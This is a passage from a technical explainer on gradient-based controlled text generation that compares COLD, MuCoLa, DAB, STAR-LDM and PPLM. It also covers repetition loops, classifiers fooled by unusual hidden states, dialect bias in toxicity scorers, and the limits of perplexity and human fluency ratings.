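For a given pₜ, this term is highest when qₜ equals pₜ. In the toy vocabulary, where "all" is more probable than "your", a draft with GPT-2's own probabilities scores −1.21. A draft that puts 0.97 on "all" and 0.01 on each other word scores −2.59, and one that puts 0.97 on "your" scores −3.92. A draft committed to the more probable word therefore scores higher than one committed to the less probable word, but an undecided draft scores higher than both.

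A finished text needs a single token at each position, and tokens that are reasonable individually may not fit together. Suppose a draft gives equal probability to "New" and "Los" at one position and to "York" and "Angeles" at the next. Taking the top token at each position separately could give "New Angeles".

COLD avoids this by using GPT-2 as a filter. It goes through the draft from left to right, finds GPT-2's k most probable tokens after the words already chosen, and takes whichever of them has the highest logit in the draft. After "New", the candidates probably include "York" but not "Angeles". The unmodified model thus truncates the list of candidates, though COLD also admits keywords from the ending.

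For filling in missing middles, k was 2. With two candidates at each position, ten positions allow at most 1,024 different texts, not counting keywords. The 2,000 updates therefore mainly choose between the two tokens GPT-2 rates most probable at each position.

### What COLD gained and what it cost

Qin, Welleck and colleagues compared three methods on 200 ART stories, using the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2. Crowdworkers rated the sentences on a five-point scale, so these scores can't be compared with DELOREAN's earlier ones.

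| Method | Grammar | Fits opening | Fits ending | Overall coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left to right, ending ignored | 4.57 | 3.95 | 2.68 | 2.70 |
| DELOREAN | 4.30 | 4.23 | 2.83 | 2.87 |
| COLD | 4.44 | 4.00 | 3.06 | 2.96 |

COLD scored 0.26 higher than left-to-right text in overall coherence and 0.13 lower in grammar. Part of the coherence gain may come from selecting among 16 samples, a possibility the table can't rule out because it has no ranked version of the left-to-right text. In the earlier tests, ranked GPT-2 had come closest to DELOREAN among the other unsupervised methods.

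The ratings are also noisy. COLD scored 4.44, 4.38 and 4.17 for grammar in three rounds of rating, apparently with the same settings. That range is nearly twice the gap between COLD and DELOREAN, so it is uncertain which produces more grammatical text.

A separate test varied the filter:

| Candidates k | Grammar | Fits ending | Overall coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.38 | 2.88 | 2.92 |
| 5 | 4.27 | 3.04 | 2.87 |
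| 10 | 4.09 | 3.09 | 2.94 |
| 50 | 3.95 | 3.07 | 2.87 |
| 100 | 3.80 | 3.03 | 2.84 |

Loosening the filter steadily worsened the grammar. The fit with the ending improved only up to k = 10, while overall coherence hardly changed. The test did not include a run without the filter, but the trend suggests that the fluency term alone would not have kept the sentences grammatical.

Qin, Welleck and colleagues also removed one term of the objective at a time and collected ratings on 125 stories. Without the ending's log probability, grammar rose from 4.17 to 4.61 and overall coherence fell from 2.83 to 2.77. Without the keyword term, grammar rose to 4.54 and coherence fell to 2.69. The keyword term, despite its tiny weight, therefore improved coherence more than the ending's log probability did. Much of COLD's advantage may come from using the right words, as in its sentence for the story about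 Arnold, "He had girlfriend who was a cat lover." The sentence links the cats to the break-up, which DELOREAN failed to do, but omits an article.

### Returning to real tokens after every update

COLD's filter acts only after the updates have finished. *Gradient-Based Constrained Sampling from Language Models* (Kumar, Paria and Tsvetkov, 2022) introduced MuCoLa, which moves one embedding per position and returns it to the nearest real token after every update. When Kumar and colleagues left out this step, most of the high-scoring drafts were garbled.

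Storing embeddings instead of logits also saves memory. In the GPT-2 model that MuCoLa used, each token's embedding has 1,280 numbers, while a full set of logits has about 50,000. MuCoLa could handle passages of up to 500 tokens, but a version that stored logits ran out of memory beyond 20 tokens.

MuCoLa sets a threshold for each constraint instead of a fixed weight, whereas PPLM's objective has no such cutoff. For example, MuCoLa can require the probability of toxicity to be below 0.01. The weight on a constraint grows while the draft violates it and shrinks toward zero once the draft satisfies it, which leaves only the language model's log probability to optimize.

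This design requires every scorer to use the language model's embedding table, so Kumar and colleagues had to retrain their classifiers around GPT-2's embeddings. Generation also takes 15 to 20 times as long as ordinary decoding. If the search fails even after restarts, MuCoLa returns an ordinary GPT-2 sample, so its fluency scores may include unsteered text.

Kumar and colleagues tested MuCoLa for toxicity on 10,000 harmless prompts with 25 continuations each. It reduced the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation from 52 percent to 8.8 percent, compared with 11.8 percent for DExperts. MuCoLa's perplexity was 29.9 and DExperts' was 38.2. Kumar and colleagues describe MuCoLa as the closest to unsteered text, but they list GPT-2's perplexity as 25.45 in their table and 38.6 in its caption. DExperts would be closer if the caption were right, but 38.6 also appears in their sentiment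 test, so the caption is probably wrong.

In the sentiment test on 20-token passages, the best version of MuCoLa raised the share of positive passages from 61 to 96 percent. Perplexity fell from GPT-2's 38.6 to 28.9, but the Dist-3 score also fell, from 0.88 to 0.74. At 50 tokens, many passages ended in repetition. Mapping MuCoLa's output back to real tokens does not prevent these loops, because the method searches for probable text.

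A test that required sentences to include given keywords allows a comparison with COLD and with NeuroLogic, a search method that does not use gradients. People rated the fluency of the sentences from 1 to 3.

| Method | Keyword coverage | Perplexity | Fluency rated by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroLogic | 91.0% | 28.6 | 2.53 |
| COLD | 94.5% | 55.0 | 2.07 |
| MuCoLa | 99.7% | 23.5 | 2.29 |

MuCoLa beat COLD on every measure. It also had lower perplexity than NeuroLogic, yet people found NeuroLogic's sentences more fluent.

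### Using gradients to propose tokens

Replacing each embedding with the nearest real one creates a different problem. If an update is small, the nearest token is the one that was already there, and the draft doesn't change. Pynadath and Zhang, in *Controlled LLM Decoding via Discrete Auto-regressive Biasing*, use the gradient to choose new tokens directly. Their method, DAB, alternates between two steps:

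1. At every position of the current draft, use the gradient to estimate how much each possible replacement would improve the constraint score, and draw a "bias token" that favours the better ones.
2. Write the passage again from left to right with the language model, lowering each token's logit in proportion to the squared distance between its embedding and the bias token's.

The sequence of bias tokens can be nonsense, because it never becomes the output. If the bias token is "excellent", words with similar embeddings, such as "great", receive only a small penalty, so the language model can still generate whichever word fits the sentence. After several rounds, DAB returns the draft that best satisfies the constraint.

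DAB sends its gradient only through the scorer to the draft's tokens, while an earlier method, BOLT, adjusts continuous biases and has to send the gradient back through the generation of the whole passage. In Pynadath and Zhang's tests, DAB generated 23 tokens a second and BOLT 9.5. BOLT's perplexity also got worse as the updates continued, while DAB's stayed stable. DAB does not calculate how well each proposal fits the language model, and relies on starting from a draft that the model has just written. DAB therefore lacks the guarantee of correct sampling that Du and colleagues obtained with an acceptance step.

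Pynadath and Zhang ran the older methods on their own keyword task. DAB's perplexity was 23, compared with 32 for BOLT, 242 for COLD and 475 for MuCoLa. DAB included the keyword 99 percent of the time, compared with 100 percent for COLD and MuCoLa, so it gave up almost no control. But the MuCoLa paper had reported a perplexity of 23.5 for MuCoLa on a different keyword task. The twentyfold gap between the two MuCoLa results probably reflects how well each team tuned the method as well as the difference in tasks. The comparison is therefore better evidence that DAB is easier to run well than that it is twenty times more fluent than MuCoLa.

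On sentiment, the classifier that guided DAB gave DAB's passages an average positive probability of 0.99, while an independent classifier trained on Yelp reviews gave them 0.89. COLD's passages scored 0.70 and 0.52. DAB's perplexity of 11.8 was lower than COLD's 15.9 and MuCoLa's 34.8, but BOLT's was slightly lower, at 9.9.

### Planning before writing

*Stop-Think-AutoRegress* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) applies the gradient before the model writes any new text. The model, STAR-LDM, reads the prompt and then generates a plan, a list of 768 numbers that represents the meaning of the text to come. It generates the plan by diffusion, starting from random noise and removing the noise in 50 steps. It then converts the plan into eight vectors, reads them after the prompt, and samples words as usual.

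Steering takes place while the plan is still forming. For a plan z and an attribute a, each step follows

∇ log p(z) + s · ∇ log p(a|z)

where s sets the strength of the steering. STAR-LDM itself supplies the first term, and a small classifier trained on noisy plans supplies the second. The plan never has to become a token, so there is no draft to round off to real words. The remaining risk is that the words fail to follow the plan. To reduce the effect of small errors in it, Lovelace and colleagues trained the writing part on plans with varying amounts of noise.

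STAR-LDM requires retraining the language model. Lovelace and colleagues started from a GPT-2 model with 770 million parameters and trained the combined system, which has 956 million parameters, on about 16 billion tokens. A user can then add a new classifier without further training of the language model, but cannot apply the method to an existing frozen model.

The STAR-LDM evaluation used 1,000 neutral prompts with ten continuations each. At s = 2.0, a separate classifier gave the passages positive-sentiment scores above 0.95, with little loss of fluency. Steering toward negative sentiment reduced positive scores almost to zero, at a lower perplexity than unsteered GPT-2 Large. STAR-LDM also balanced control and perplexity better than DExperts for negative sentiment and toxicity. At s = 5.0, it sharply reduced toxicity while its wording stayed about as varied as the base model's.

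A comparison without attribute steering used 64-token continuations of 5,000 web texts. Perplexity was computed with a newer model, Llama-3.2-3B, and MAUVE was used to measure how closely the continuations as a set resembled human writing.

| Model | Perplexity | MAUVE (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 30.5 | 85.2 |
| GPT-2 XL | 27.1 | 86.6 |
| STAR-LDM, normal prompt influence | 36.1 | 94.6 |
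| STAR-LDM, prompt influence doubled | 29.8 | 94.0 |

With normal settings, STAR-LDM's text had higher perplexity than GPT-2 Large's. Doubling the prompt's influence on the plan brought perplexity just below GPT-2 Large's and barely changed the MAUVE score. Planning may not explain all of the MAUVE gain, because STAR-LDM's training data also included billions of tokens of web text that GPT-2's did not.

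Lovelace and colleagues also had Claude 3.7 Sonnet judge continuations of 200 four-sentence stories. It chose STAR-LDM's continuations over GPT-2 XL's more than 70 percent of the time on coherence and common sense. The stories had no fixed ending, so the test did not cover DELOREAN's original problem. Steering a plan toward a known ending would require a scorer that estimates, from the plan alone, how likely that ending is to follow.

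## How steering fails and how to repair it

Most of PPLM's failures are easy to see in the text, but they don't all have the same fix. A smaller step size usually stops the model from repeating one word, but it won't correct a toxicity classifier that mislabels a dialect as abusive.

### One word takes over

When the prompt "The potato" was steered toward science at increasing step sizes, the text stayed readable up to α = 0.04 and collapsed into repetition at 0.05. The passage at 0.05 opens normally, with sentences about the potato chip as a treat and whether it is safe for humans. The next sentence begins "Scientists experiment and experiment" and then repeats only "experiment". At 0.1, the repetition starts after "which scientists at the lab".

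The readable passages show few signs of the loop that follows at a higher α. As α rises from 0.0001 to 0.04, they contain 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 6 and 2 words from the science list, counting only exact matches ("research" but not "researchers"). A user who raised α until the topic looked strong enough could therefore go from readable text to a loop in one step. The passage at 0.04 does mention electrons five times in two sentences, but a count of listed words misses this milder repetition because "electron" is not on the list.

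The largest usable step size also varies between samples. The series has a readable passage at α = 0.03, but Dathathri and colleagues show two others with the same prefix, topic and step size that collapsed into repeating a single word, "experiment" in one and "science" in the other.

Fixed steering vectors have a similar limit. In tests on toxicity, fear and sadness, *A Coin Flip Per Token* found that the effect of steering levelled off as its strength rose. Past a certain strength, perplexity and repetition got sharply worse while the attribute increased little.

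### How a keyword makes itself likelier

*Learning to Break the Loop* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) measured how strongly language models tend to repeat earlier text by feeding a 750-million-parameter model the same sentence up to 100 times in a row. A single earlier copy raised the probability of more than 90 percent of the sentence's tokens. The average probability rose with almost every further copy until it levelled off, and it rose faster for sentences that were more probable to begin with. *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) reports that one repeated token is enough to start this effect.

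PPLM's word-list objective strengthens this tendency because it pushes hardest on whichever listed word is already most probable. Suppose "experiment" and "theory" each have a probability of 0.01 and the other listed words have almost none. The objective's slope with respect to each of these two words' logits is then 0.49. If "experiment" appears in the text and its probability rises to 0.04, its slope rises to 0.76 and the slope for "theory" falls to 0.19. The next update makes "experiment" even more likely, it is sampled again, and the cycle continues.

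Random sampling normally interrupts such loops. Xu, Liu and colleagues suggest this is because sampled sentences start out less probable than those produced by always choosing the top token, and because a random draw can end a loop that has begun. PPLM samples from ten candidate tokens, but this doesn't help once one token has nearly all the probability.

By that stage, the gradient has little effect. Once the listed words have a total probability of 0.99, the gradient on their logits totals only 0.01 in magnitude, and the KL penalty and fusion have weakened too. The repeated words in the context can now keep the loop going without further steering, so a repair has to act before the loop starts.

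Newer models still loop even without steering. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025), Pipis, Garg and colleagues ran open reasoning models on competition mathematics. They counted a response as looping if some run of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times. When the models always took the most probable token, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30 percent of responses, and its larger teacher model, QwQ-32B, looped in 4 percent. Raising the temperature, which makes less probable tokens more likely to be drawn, removed most of the loops. But the smaller model's responses remained much longer than its teacher's, so Pipis and colleagues call raising the temperature a stopgap.

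One of their explanations may also apply to steering. Suppose a model should make progress with probability 0.7 and repeat itself with probability 0.3, but can't distinguish the right next step from four others. It spreads the 0.7 evenly over all five, giving each 0.14, and repetition becomes the most probable single choice. A topic that doesn't suit the prefix could create the same imbalance. For example, a text about potatoes can bring in science in many ways, each with a small probability, while a keyword already in the text is easy to repeat.

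### Stopping the updates after 20 tokens

To show the effect of early stopping, Dathathri and colleagues generated pairs of passages at α = 0.03 with identical settings, except that one passage in each pair had no updates after the first 20 tokens.

In one pair, both passages begin with the title "The potato chip experiment" and a question about wasting food. They are identical up to "A potato chip experiment, or", which is about where early stopping ends the updates. The passage with continued updates then only repeats "experiment". The early-stopped passage defines a "chip experiment" as a way to measure how easily food is converted into a drug, then uses "experiment" three more times in ordinary sentences. Its claims make little sense, but it is grammatical and stays on topic.

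The topic probably persists because the earlier shifts remain in the history and the text is already about an experiment. Both influences may fade in a text longer than this example, which has fewer than 100 words. The pairs show that early stopping can prevent a loop, but not how often it does.

Reducing α weakens steering from the first token, while early stopping keeps it at full strength for the opening tokens, which largely set the passage's direction, so early stopping is worth trying when a smaller α lets the passage drift off topic. The right place to stop depends on the passage, since stopping after 20 tokens would not remove a loop that had already started.

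Xu, Liu and colleagues propose a different repair, DITTO, which fine-tunes the model on artificially repeated sentences until it gives each further repetition a lower probability. DITTO reduced repetition without raising perplexity, but it is only an option for users who can fine-tune the model before steering it.

### High scores for poor text

Repetition is one example of a wider problem, in which the text gets worse as the attribute model's score rises. Dathathri and colleagues warn that unchecked updates quickly produce adversarial or fooling examples, like those seen in image generation.

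Steering can raise a classifier's score without improving the text. Suppose a linear classifier computes the log-odds that a text is positive as w·h + b, where h is a hidden state, and real reviews give log-odds between −4 and 4. Moving h further along w can raise the log-odds to 10, a probability of 0.99995, although no real review has such a state. The classifier's training gives no reason to trust its score there. The language model's later layers were also trained only on ordinary states, so they may produce poor text from this one.

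*Why Steering Works* (2026) models steering by assuming that hidden states from ordinary text lie near a particular region, and that the rest of the network handles a state less reliably the further steering moves it from that region. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) reports that a fixed steering vector often has to be about as long as the hidden state, or longer. Its repair uses a generative model of ordinary hidden states to move each steered state back toward them. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this improved the trade-off between the wanted concept and fluency, as rated by another language model.

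In *The Illusion of Control*, Bing and Shao (2026) measured this failure at several stages. They trained an encoder to compress a review into a short code, with 32 numbers for each of four attributes: sentiment, cuisine, tense and a gender label. Small classifiers predict the attributes from the code, and another network uses the code to change the hidden states at every layer of a language model. To write a review with chosen attributes, they used 50 gradient steps to find a code that the classifiers scored highly for those attributes.

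The search raised the classifiers' scores, but separately trained classifiers found the chosen attributes in the reviews no more often than chance (about 42.5 percent).

| Source of the code | Accuracy, GPT-2 (124M) | Accuracy, Llama 3.2 (1B) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient search alone | 43.0% | 41.5% |
| Gradient search with a penalty for unusual codes | 57.5% | 52.9% |
| Predicted average code for the chosen attributes | 67.7% | 81.7% |

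With gradient search alone, the text either repeated itself or drifted away from reviews. The searched codes lay 3.3 to 3.7 from the centre of the training codes, on a scale where a real review's code lies about 1 away. In the Llama model, the resulting change to the hidden state was 3.3 times the size of the state itself at the first layer and 85 times at the last.

The penalty for unusual codes also reduced perplexity from about 130 to about 20. A second penalty, which applied only outside the usual range of codes, raised accuracy by 8.5 and 9.0 percentage points on the two models, so the improvement didn't depend on pulling every code toward the average. The most accurate method in the table replaced search with a small network that predicted the average code of real reviews with the chosen attributes. This kept the code within the usual range.

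This experiment is harsher than PPLM, which takes a few short steps and has a weak fluency term. But PPLM also did badly on the reviews benchmark. Bing and Shao quote published scores of 42.5 and 40.6 percent on its two splits, which is about chance. Those scores don't show whether the cause was unusual hidden states, poor settings or something else.

### Checking the text with a second scorer

The classifier that guides generation can't independently test the result. High accuracy on it is expected, so *Mix and Match* (2022) also reports accuracy on an external classifier. The DAB method in the previous section showed a gap between its results on the guiding classifier and on an independent one.

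An external score should be compared with the score for unsteered text. Dathathri and colleagues checked their sentiment passages with a classifier trained on a different set of film reviews. It labeled 64.4 percent of passages from PPLM without reranking as having the target sentiment, but also 52.2 percent of unsteered passages. Human judges put the figures at 39.6 and 19.3 percent. Steering therefore raised the rate by about 12 points on the classifier's labels and 20 on the judges' ratings. The two measures are not equivalent, because the judges compared passages in pairs and could choose "neither".

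A separately trained classifier can also be badly wrong. For a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned to write positive text, the external classifier labeled 77.8 percent of passages positive, but people rated only 26.7 percent positive. The PPLM paper's main table gives 13.3 percent, probably because it averages in a zero for negative sentiment, which this model was not fine-tuned to write. People therefore still need to read a sample of the passages.

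Zheng, Shi and colleagues (2023) show in *An Invariant Learning Characterization of Controlled Text Generation* that control can be poor when the text to be scored differs from the scorer's training data. They propose training the scorer on several kinds of text and favouring cues that predict the attribute in all of them. This should make the gradient more reliable on unfamiliar prompts, but it can't cover every strange state an optimiser might reach.

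### Updates that the sentence did not need

PPLM updates the hidden states before every token, including tokens that have little to do with the attribute. In *Change or Not*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2021) argue that PPLM loses fluency in sentiment steering because too much modification makes the hidden states unstable. They also argue that the classifier gives poor guidance because it judges partial text.

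The first method, the fixed threshold, draws two candidates for each token, one from the unmodified distribution and one from the steered distribution. It looks up both words in a lexicon that rates the valence of 20,000 English words from 0 (very negative) to 1 (very positive). Words outside the lexicon count as 0.5. The steered word replaces the unmodified one only if it changes the valence by more than 0.01.

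For example, steering should be allowed to change "ordinary" to "wonderful", but not "the" to "a", because that change has little to do with sentiment. The threshold is very low for a scale from 0 to 1, so the method probably works mainly by blocking swaps between neutral words and has little effect on how strong the sentiment words are.

The second method, the dynamic threshold, also takes into account how much sentiment the passage already has. It adds this term to PPLM's loss:

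L = Σ p(w) · | (V(w₁) + … + V(wₜ₋₁) + V(w)) / t − V(target) |

Here V is a word's valence, w₁ to wₜ₋₁ are the words already generated, and the sum covers the ten most probable next words w. The target is 0.6 for positive text and 0.4 for negative text.

Suppose the first nine words of a positive passage have an average valence of 0.50. A tenth word with a valence of 0.95 would raise the average to 0.545, closer to the target than the 0.50 that a neutral word would leave. If the first nine words already averaged 0.62, the strong word would raise the average to 0.653 and a neutral word would lower it to 0.608, so the term would favour the neutral word. The cutoff stays at 0.01, but once the passage is positive enough, the steered candidate becomes less likely to differ from the unmodified one.

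Xu, Zhao and colleagues kept PPLM's other settings and generated 500 passages for each sentiment, ten from each of 50 prompts. Three annotators also judged 45 passages for each sentiment.

| Measure | PPLM | Fixed threshold | Dynamic threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment accuracy, classifier | 59.6% | 61.4% | 63.7% |
| Sentiment accuracy, people | 38% | 43% | 50% |
| Perplexity | 48.4 | 44.1 | 45.2 |
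| Dist-3 | 0.806 | 0.851 | 0.850 |
| Fluency rated by people (1 to 5) | 2.95 | 3.70 | 3.65 |

Human ratings of fluency improved most clearly, rising by 0.70 to 0.75 points. Sentiment improved less, and in human judgments only the dynamic threshold was significantly better than PPLM. A smaller step size would normally raise fluency but weaken sentiment, so improving both suggests that many of PPLM's updates hurt fluency without helping sentiment.

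Neither method saves computation, because PPLM must still calculate the steered distribution before rejecting its word. The lexicon also rates words in isolation, so "good" gets the same valence after "not" as after "very". *A Coin Flip Per Token* uses a simpler way to reduce the number of interventions, choosing at random which tokens to steer. This needs no lexicon, but it can skip a token where steering would have helped.

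### The scorer's biases reach the text

A classifier can also steer the model reliably toward the wrong thing. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) studied this with GPT-2 medium in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*. They compared PPLM with fine-tuning on nontoxic text, a filter that keeps the least toxic of ten outputs, and GeDi, which uses a second language model to reweight next-token probabilities. The training data were online comments that people had labelled toxic or nontoxic.

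They first measured the detoxified models' perplexity on existing tweets. PPLM raised it by a factor of 2.1 on nontoxic tweets in White-aligned English, their term for the counterpart to African-American English, and by a factor of 4.3 on nontoxic tweets that mentioned minority identities with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". The typical probability of a token therefore fell to about 48 percent of its original value in the first group and 23 percent in the second.

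Those two groups of tweets came from different collections, so their subject matter may explain some of the gap. The comparison between dialects is better controlled, because each tweet in African-American English had an equivalent in White-aligned English. Perplexity again rose disproportionately on the African-American English versions. Stronger detoxification widened the gap. With GeDi, perplexity on African-American English went from about three times to almost 400 times that on White-aligned English.

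For the human ratings, Xu, Pathak and colleagues prompted each model with the first halves of 50 tweets in each dialect and had it add 30 tokens. Three crowdworkers compared each continuation with one from ordinary GPT-2. All the methods reduced toxicity, but the detoxified continuations of African-American English prompts did consistently worse on topic, fluency and style than those of White-aligned prompts. The largest drop was in staying on topic.

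One pair of prompts described confronting a man who was disrespecting a woman. PPLM continued the White-aligned version with a plausible clause about getting the man to leave. It continued the African-American English version with "in heaven and he was like, 'Oh you're from Michigan'". The second continuation is not toxic, but it no longer follows the story.

Xu, Pathak and colleagues attribute the bias to spurious correlations, meaning patterns in the training labels that don't reflect real toxicity. Annotators unfamiliar with African-American English often mark harmless sentences in it as toxic. Many toxic comments are aimed at minorities, so words for these groups appear disproportionately in toxic examples. A classifier trained on this data gives higher toxicity scores to both the dialect and the identity words, so PPLM's gradient steers away from them. Some of the overall loss of quality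 probably comes from using a classifier trained on comments to steer tweets.

An external toxicity classifier may not reveal the problem, because it can have the same bias. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese et al., 2021) applied PPLM and other methods to a 1.4-billion-parameter model and scored the output with Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier. With PPLM, the chance that at least one of 25 continuations of a nontoxic prompt was scored as toxic fell from 44 to 25 percent. But when human raters checked strongly detoxified output, they found that most of the passages with high toxicity scores were not toxic. Identity words were disproportionately common in these false alarms.

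Average perplexity can hide the bias too. Welbl and colleagues prove that if a filter accepts every text with probability at least ε, it raises the loss per token on a text of n tokens by at most −ln(ε)/n. Suppose a filter accepts 50-token passages about women only one time in 100 and always accepts everything else. Perplexity on the passages about women would rise by less than 10 percent, even though they would almost disappear from the output. The proof covers filtering, but Welbl and colleagues see a similar risk with PPLM.

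The main repair is to improve the scorer, through better labelling or training methods that give less weight to spurious cues. Xu, Pathak and colleagues caution that existing methods for removing such bias are far from perfect. Anyone using a toxicity classifier for steering should first test it on harmless sentences that differ only in dialect or in the group they mention. Weaker steering limits the damage but leaves the classifier's bias in place. Sentiment classifiers need the same test, because their training data often contain racial biases.

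### Diagnosing a steered passage

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check | First repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| One keyword repeats to the end | Each repetition makes the next more likely | Find the token where the loop starts | Reduce α, or stop the updates before that token |
| The guiding classifier gives a high score but readers disagree | Hidden states or text unlike the classifier's training data | Compare steered and unsteered text with a second classifier and human readers | Take smaller steps and train the scorer on more varied text |
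| Odd words appear where sentiment is not at stake | Updates at tokens that did not need them | Compare the steered and unmodified candidates for each token | Keep the unmodified word unless the steered one changes the sentiment |
| Text gets worse for certain dialects or groups | Biased labels in the scorer's training data | Test matched prompts that differ only in dialect or group | Correct or replace the scorer |

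## How much fluency is lost

PPLM usually reduces fluency, but published estimates range from a loss that readers barely notice to a perplexity five or six times the unmodified model's. The PPLM paper has the most useful data because its ablation, which switches parts of the method on and off, separates the effect of the gradient updates from that of reranking.

### The ablation in the PPLM paper

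Dathathri and colleagues generated passages in four ways: with unmodified GPT-2, with unmodified GPT-2 and reranking, with gradient updates alone, and with both gradient updates and reranking. For topics, they combined seven word lists with 20 prefixes such as "In summary" and generated three passages for each combination, or 420 passages per method. For sentiment, they used 15 prefixes such as "The lake" and generated 90 passages per method, half meant to be very positive and half very negative.

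Nine annotators judged the results, with three assigned to each pair of passages. They picked the passage that fitted the attribute better, or answered "both" or "neither", without knowing which method had produced which passage. They also rated each passage's fluency from 1 ("not fluent at all") to 5 ("very fluent").

| Method | On topic | Fluency (topics) | Perplexity (topics) | Right sentiment | Fluency (sentiment) | Perplexity (sentiment) |
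|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 11.1% | 3.60 | 39.9 | 19.3% | 3.54 | 42.1 |
| Reranking alone | 15.8% | 3.68 | 38.4 | 41.5% | 3.65 | 44.6 |
| Updates alone | 46.9% | 3.39 | 43.6 | 39.6% | 2.79 | 41.8 |
| Updates and reranking | 51.7% | 3.52 | 44.0 | 73.7% | 3.29 | 46.6 |

For topics, the gradient updates raised relevance by 36 percentage points and lowered fluency by 0.21, a drop more than three times the difference that chance would typically produce in samples of this size. Reranking added another 5 points of relevance and recovered more than half of the lost fluency. The remaining fluency gap of 0.08 between the full method and the unmodified model is small enough to be chance.

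Sentiment steering reduced fluency much more. The updates alone lowered it by 0.75, and with reranking it was still 0.25 below the unmodified model's. Reranking alone was almost as accurate as the updates alone, with a fluency of 3.65 instead of 2.79. It also needs less computation, since generating ten ordinary samples takes about a quarter as much as generating one passage with ten classifier updates per token. For this task, the updates were therefore worth using only with reranking, and the combination raised accuracy to 73.7 percent.

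Steering toward positive text with the updates alone raised accuracy from 3.7 to 41.5 percent and lowered fluency from 3.41 to 2.74. Steering toward negative text raised accuracy only from 34.8 to 37.8 percent, but fluency still fell from 3.67 to 2.84. The settings were the same in both directions, so the loss of fluency seems to depend much more on how far the updates move the hidden states than on whether they improve accuracy. The result was worse in a smaller test with a clickbait classifier, where the updates alone lowered fluency from 3.46 to 2.85 and the share of passages that read as clickbait fell from 36.3 to 33.3 percent.

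When word lists were used for steering, fluency fell more on topics where steering had more effect. The next table shows the changes from the unmodified model to updates alone. It omits the topics space and computers because their printed relevance figures are inconsistent with the paper's average.

| Topic | Relevance (points) | Fluency | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military | +14.5 | +0.06 | +7.0 |
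| Legal | +22.2 | −0.08 | +3.1 |
| Science | +25.0 | −0.14 | +2.9 |
| Politics | +51.7 | −0.29 | +8.1 |
| Religion | +51.7 | −0.46 | −7.6 |

Each row is based on only 60 passages per method, so any single figure could easily be off, but the order is consistent. The likely reason is that the normalisation for word lists keeps updates small wherever the gradient is small. When the model is hard to steer towards a topic, PPLM then changes little and loses little fluency, whereas the classifier's updates have the same length at every token.

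### Why perplexity missed the loss

Changes in perplexity did not always match annotators' fluency ratings. Perplexity rose for military text, which annotators found as fluent as before, and fell for religious text, which lost the most fluency. In the sentiment test, annotators saw a clear loss from the updates, but perplexity went from 42.1 to 41.8. The paper's separate figures for positive and negative text average to 41.9 before the updates and 42.1 after, so the direction of the change is uncertain.

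Steering can damage text by adding out-of-place words, which raise perplexity, or by causing repetition and stock phrases, which lower it. Suppose every unsteered passage has a perplexity of 42. Steering leaves 40 percent of them unchanged, turns 30 percent into repetitive text with a perplexity of 10, and adds out-of-place words to the other 30 percent, raising their perplexity to 74. The average is still 42, although 60 percent of the passages are worse.

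A passage can become too predictable without repeating a single word. One of PPLM's positive examples calls a chicken "wonderfully moist, perfectly delicious, superbly fresh". After the first pair of adverb and adjective, a language model can easily predict another, but a reader notices the padding. Full loops lower perplexity much more. If the first 20 tokens of a passage have an average probability of 1 in 40 and the next 30 repeat a word at a probability of 0.9 each, the perplexity of the whole passage is only 4.7.

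The sentiment test also used too few passages to detect a moderate change in perplexity. The standard deviation between passages was about 34, so a difference of up to 10 between two averages of 90 passages each could be due to chance.

In *LingGen*, Elgaar and Amiri (2024) report a case where low perplexity is misleading. They used PPLM to steer OPT-350M, which is about as large as PPLM's GPT-2, toward numerical targets for up to 40 features of style, such as word count and the proportion of distinct words. PPLM's text had a perplexity of 10.7, compared with 12.7 for the unmodified model and 35.4 for the human-written reference texts, so ranking by perplexity alone would place PPLM's text above the human writing.

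PPLM's output was further from the targets than the unmodified model's, with an average squared error of 5.99 compared with 2.00. PPLM missed the target number of words by 51 on average, compared with 14 for the unmodified model, and the target share of different words by 30 percentage points, compared with 11. Long, repetitive passages would explain both errors and the low perplexity. But the published errors don't show whether the texts were too long or too short, and the study's human raters did not judge PPLM's output.

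Fluent text can also have a high perplexity. On the topic task, CTRL, a large model trained with control codes, had a perplexity of 24.5, and PPLM with reranking had 44.0. But annotators comparing the two rated them almost equally fluent, at 3.63 and 3.61. Weighted decoding also had a lower perplexity than PPLM, at 32.1, but annotators comparing those two rated it less fluent, at 3.48 against 3.87 for PPLM. When Madotto and colleagues compared weighted decoding with PPLM in dialogue, PPLM had the lower perplexity.

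### What distinct n-grams and human ratings miss

Distinct n-gram scores detect repetitive loops, which get good perplexity scores, but they don't measure meaning or grammar. Shuffling the words of a good paragraph leaves its Dist-1 score unchanged and usually raises Dist-2 and Dist-3, because it breaks up repeated phrases. A method that inserts random words can therefore score as more diverse than ordinary writing.

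The scores from PPLM's sentiment test are also inconclusive. In the paper's main table, Dist-1 falls from 0.37 to 0.33 with updates alone, which suggests more repetition, but in the detailed table it rises to 0.45 for each sentiment. Scoring both sentiments together would lower the combined figure, but the unmodified model's scores show no such drop, so one of the tables is probably wrong.

Human ratings are the best of these measures for comparing methods within one session, but they depend on what else the annotators read. PPLM's topic passages with reranking scored 3.52 in the ablation and 3.87 when annotators compared them with weighted decoding. Its sentiment passages scored 3.29 and 3.75 in the same two comparisons. The passages were apparently the same in both sessions, yet the topic rating shifted by more than the 0.21 lost to the updates. Fluency ratings from different papers therefore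 can't be compared.

Fluency ratings also don't measure whether a passage makes sense. The story about a potato beetle on Mars is made of acceptable phrases, so an annotator could reasonably give it a 4. Ratings of single passages can't detect a loss of variety either, because a method that wrote the same excellent paragraph every time would get top marks from people who each saw it once. *GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020) points out that a model with more sharply peaked probabilities tends to write better but less varied samples.

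### Detoxification in the PPLM paper

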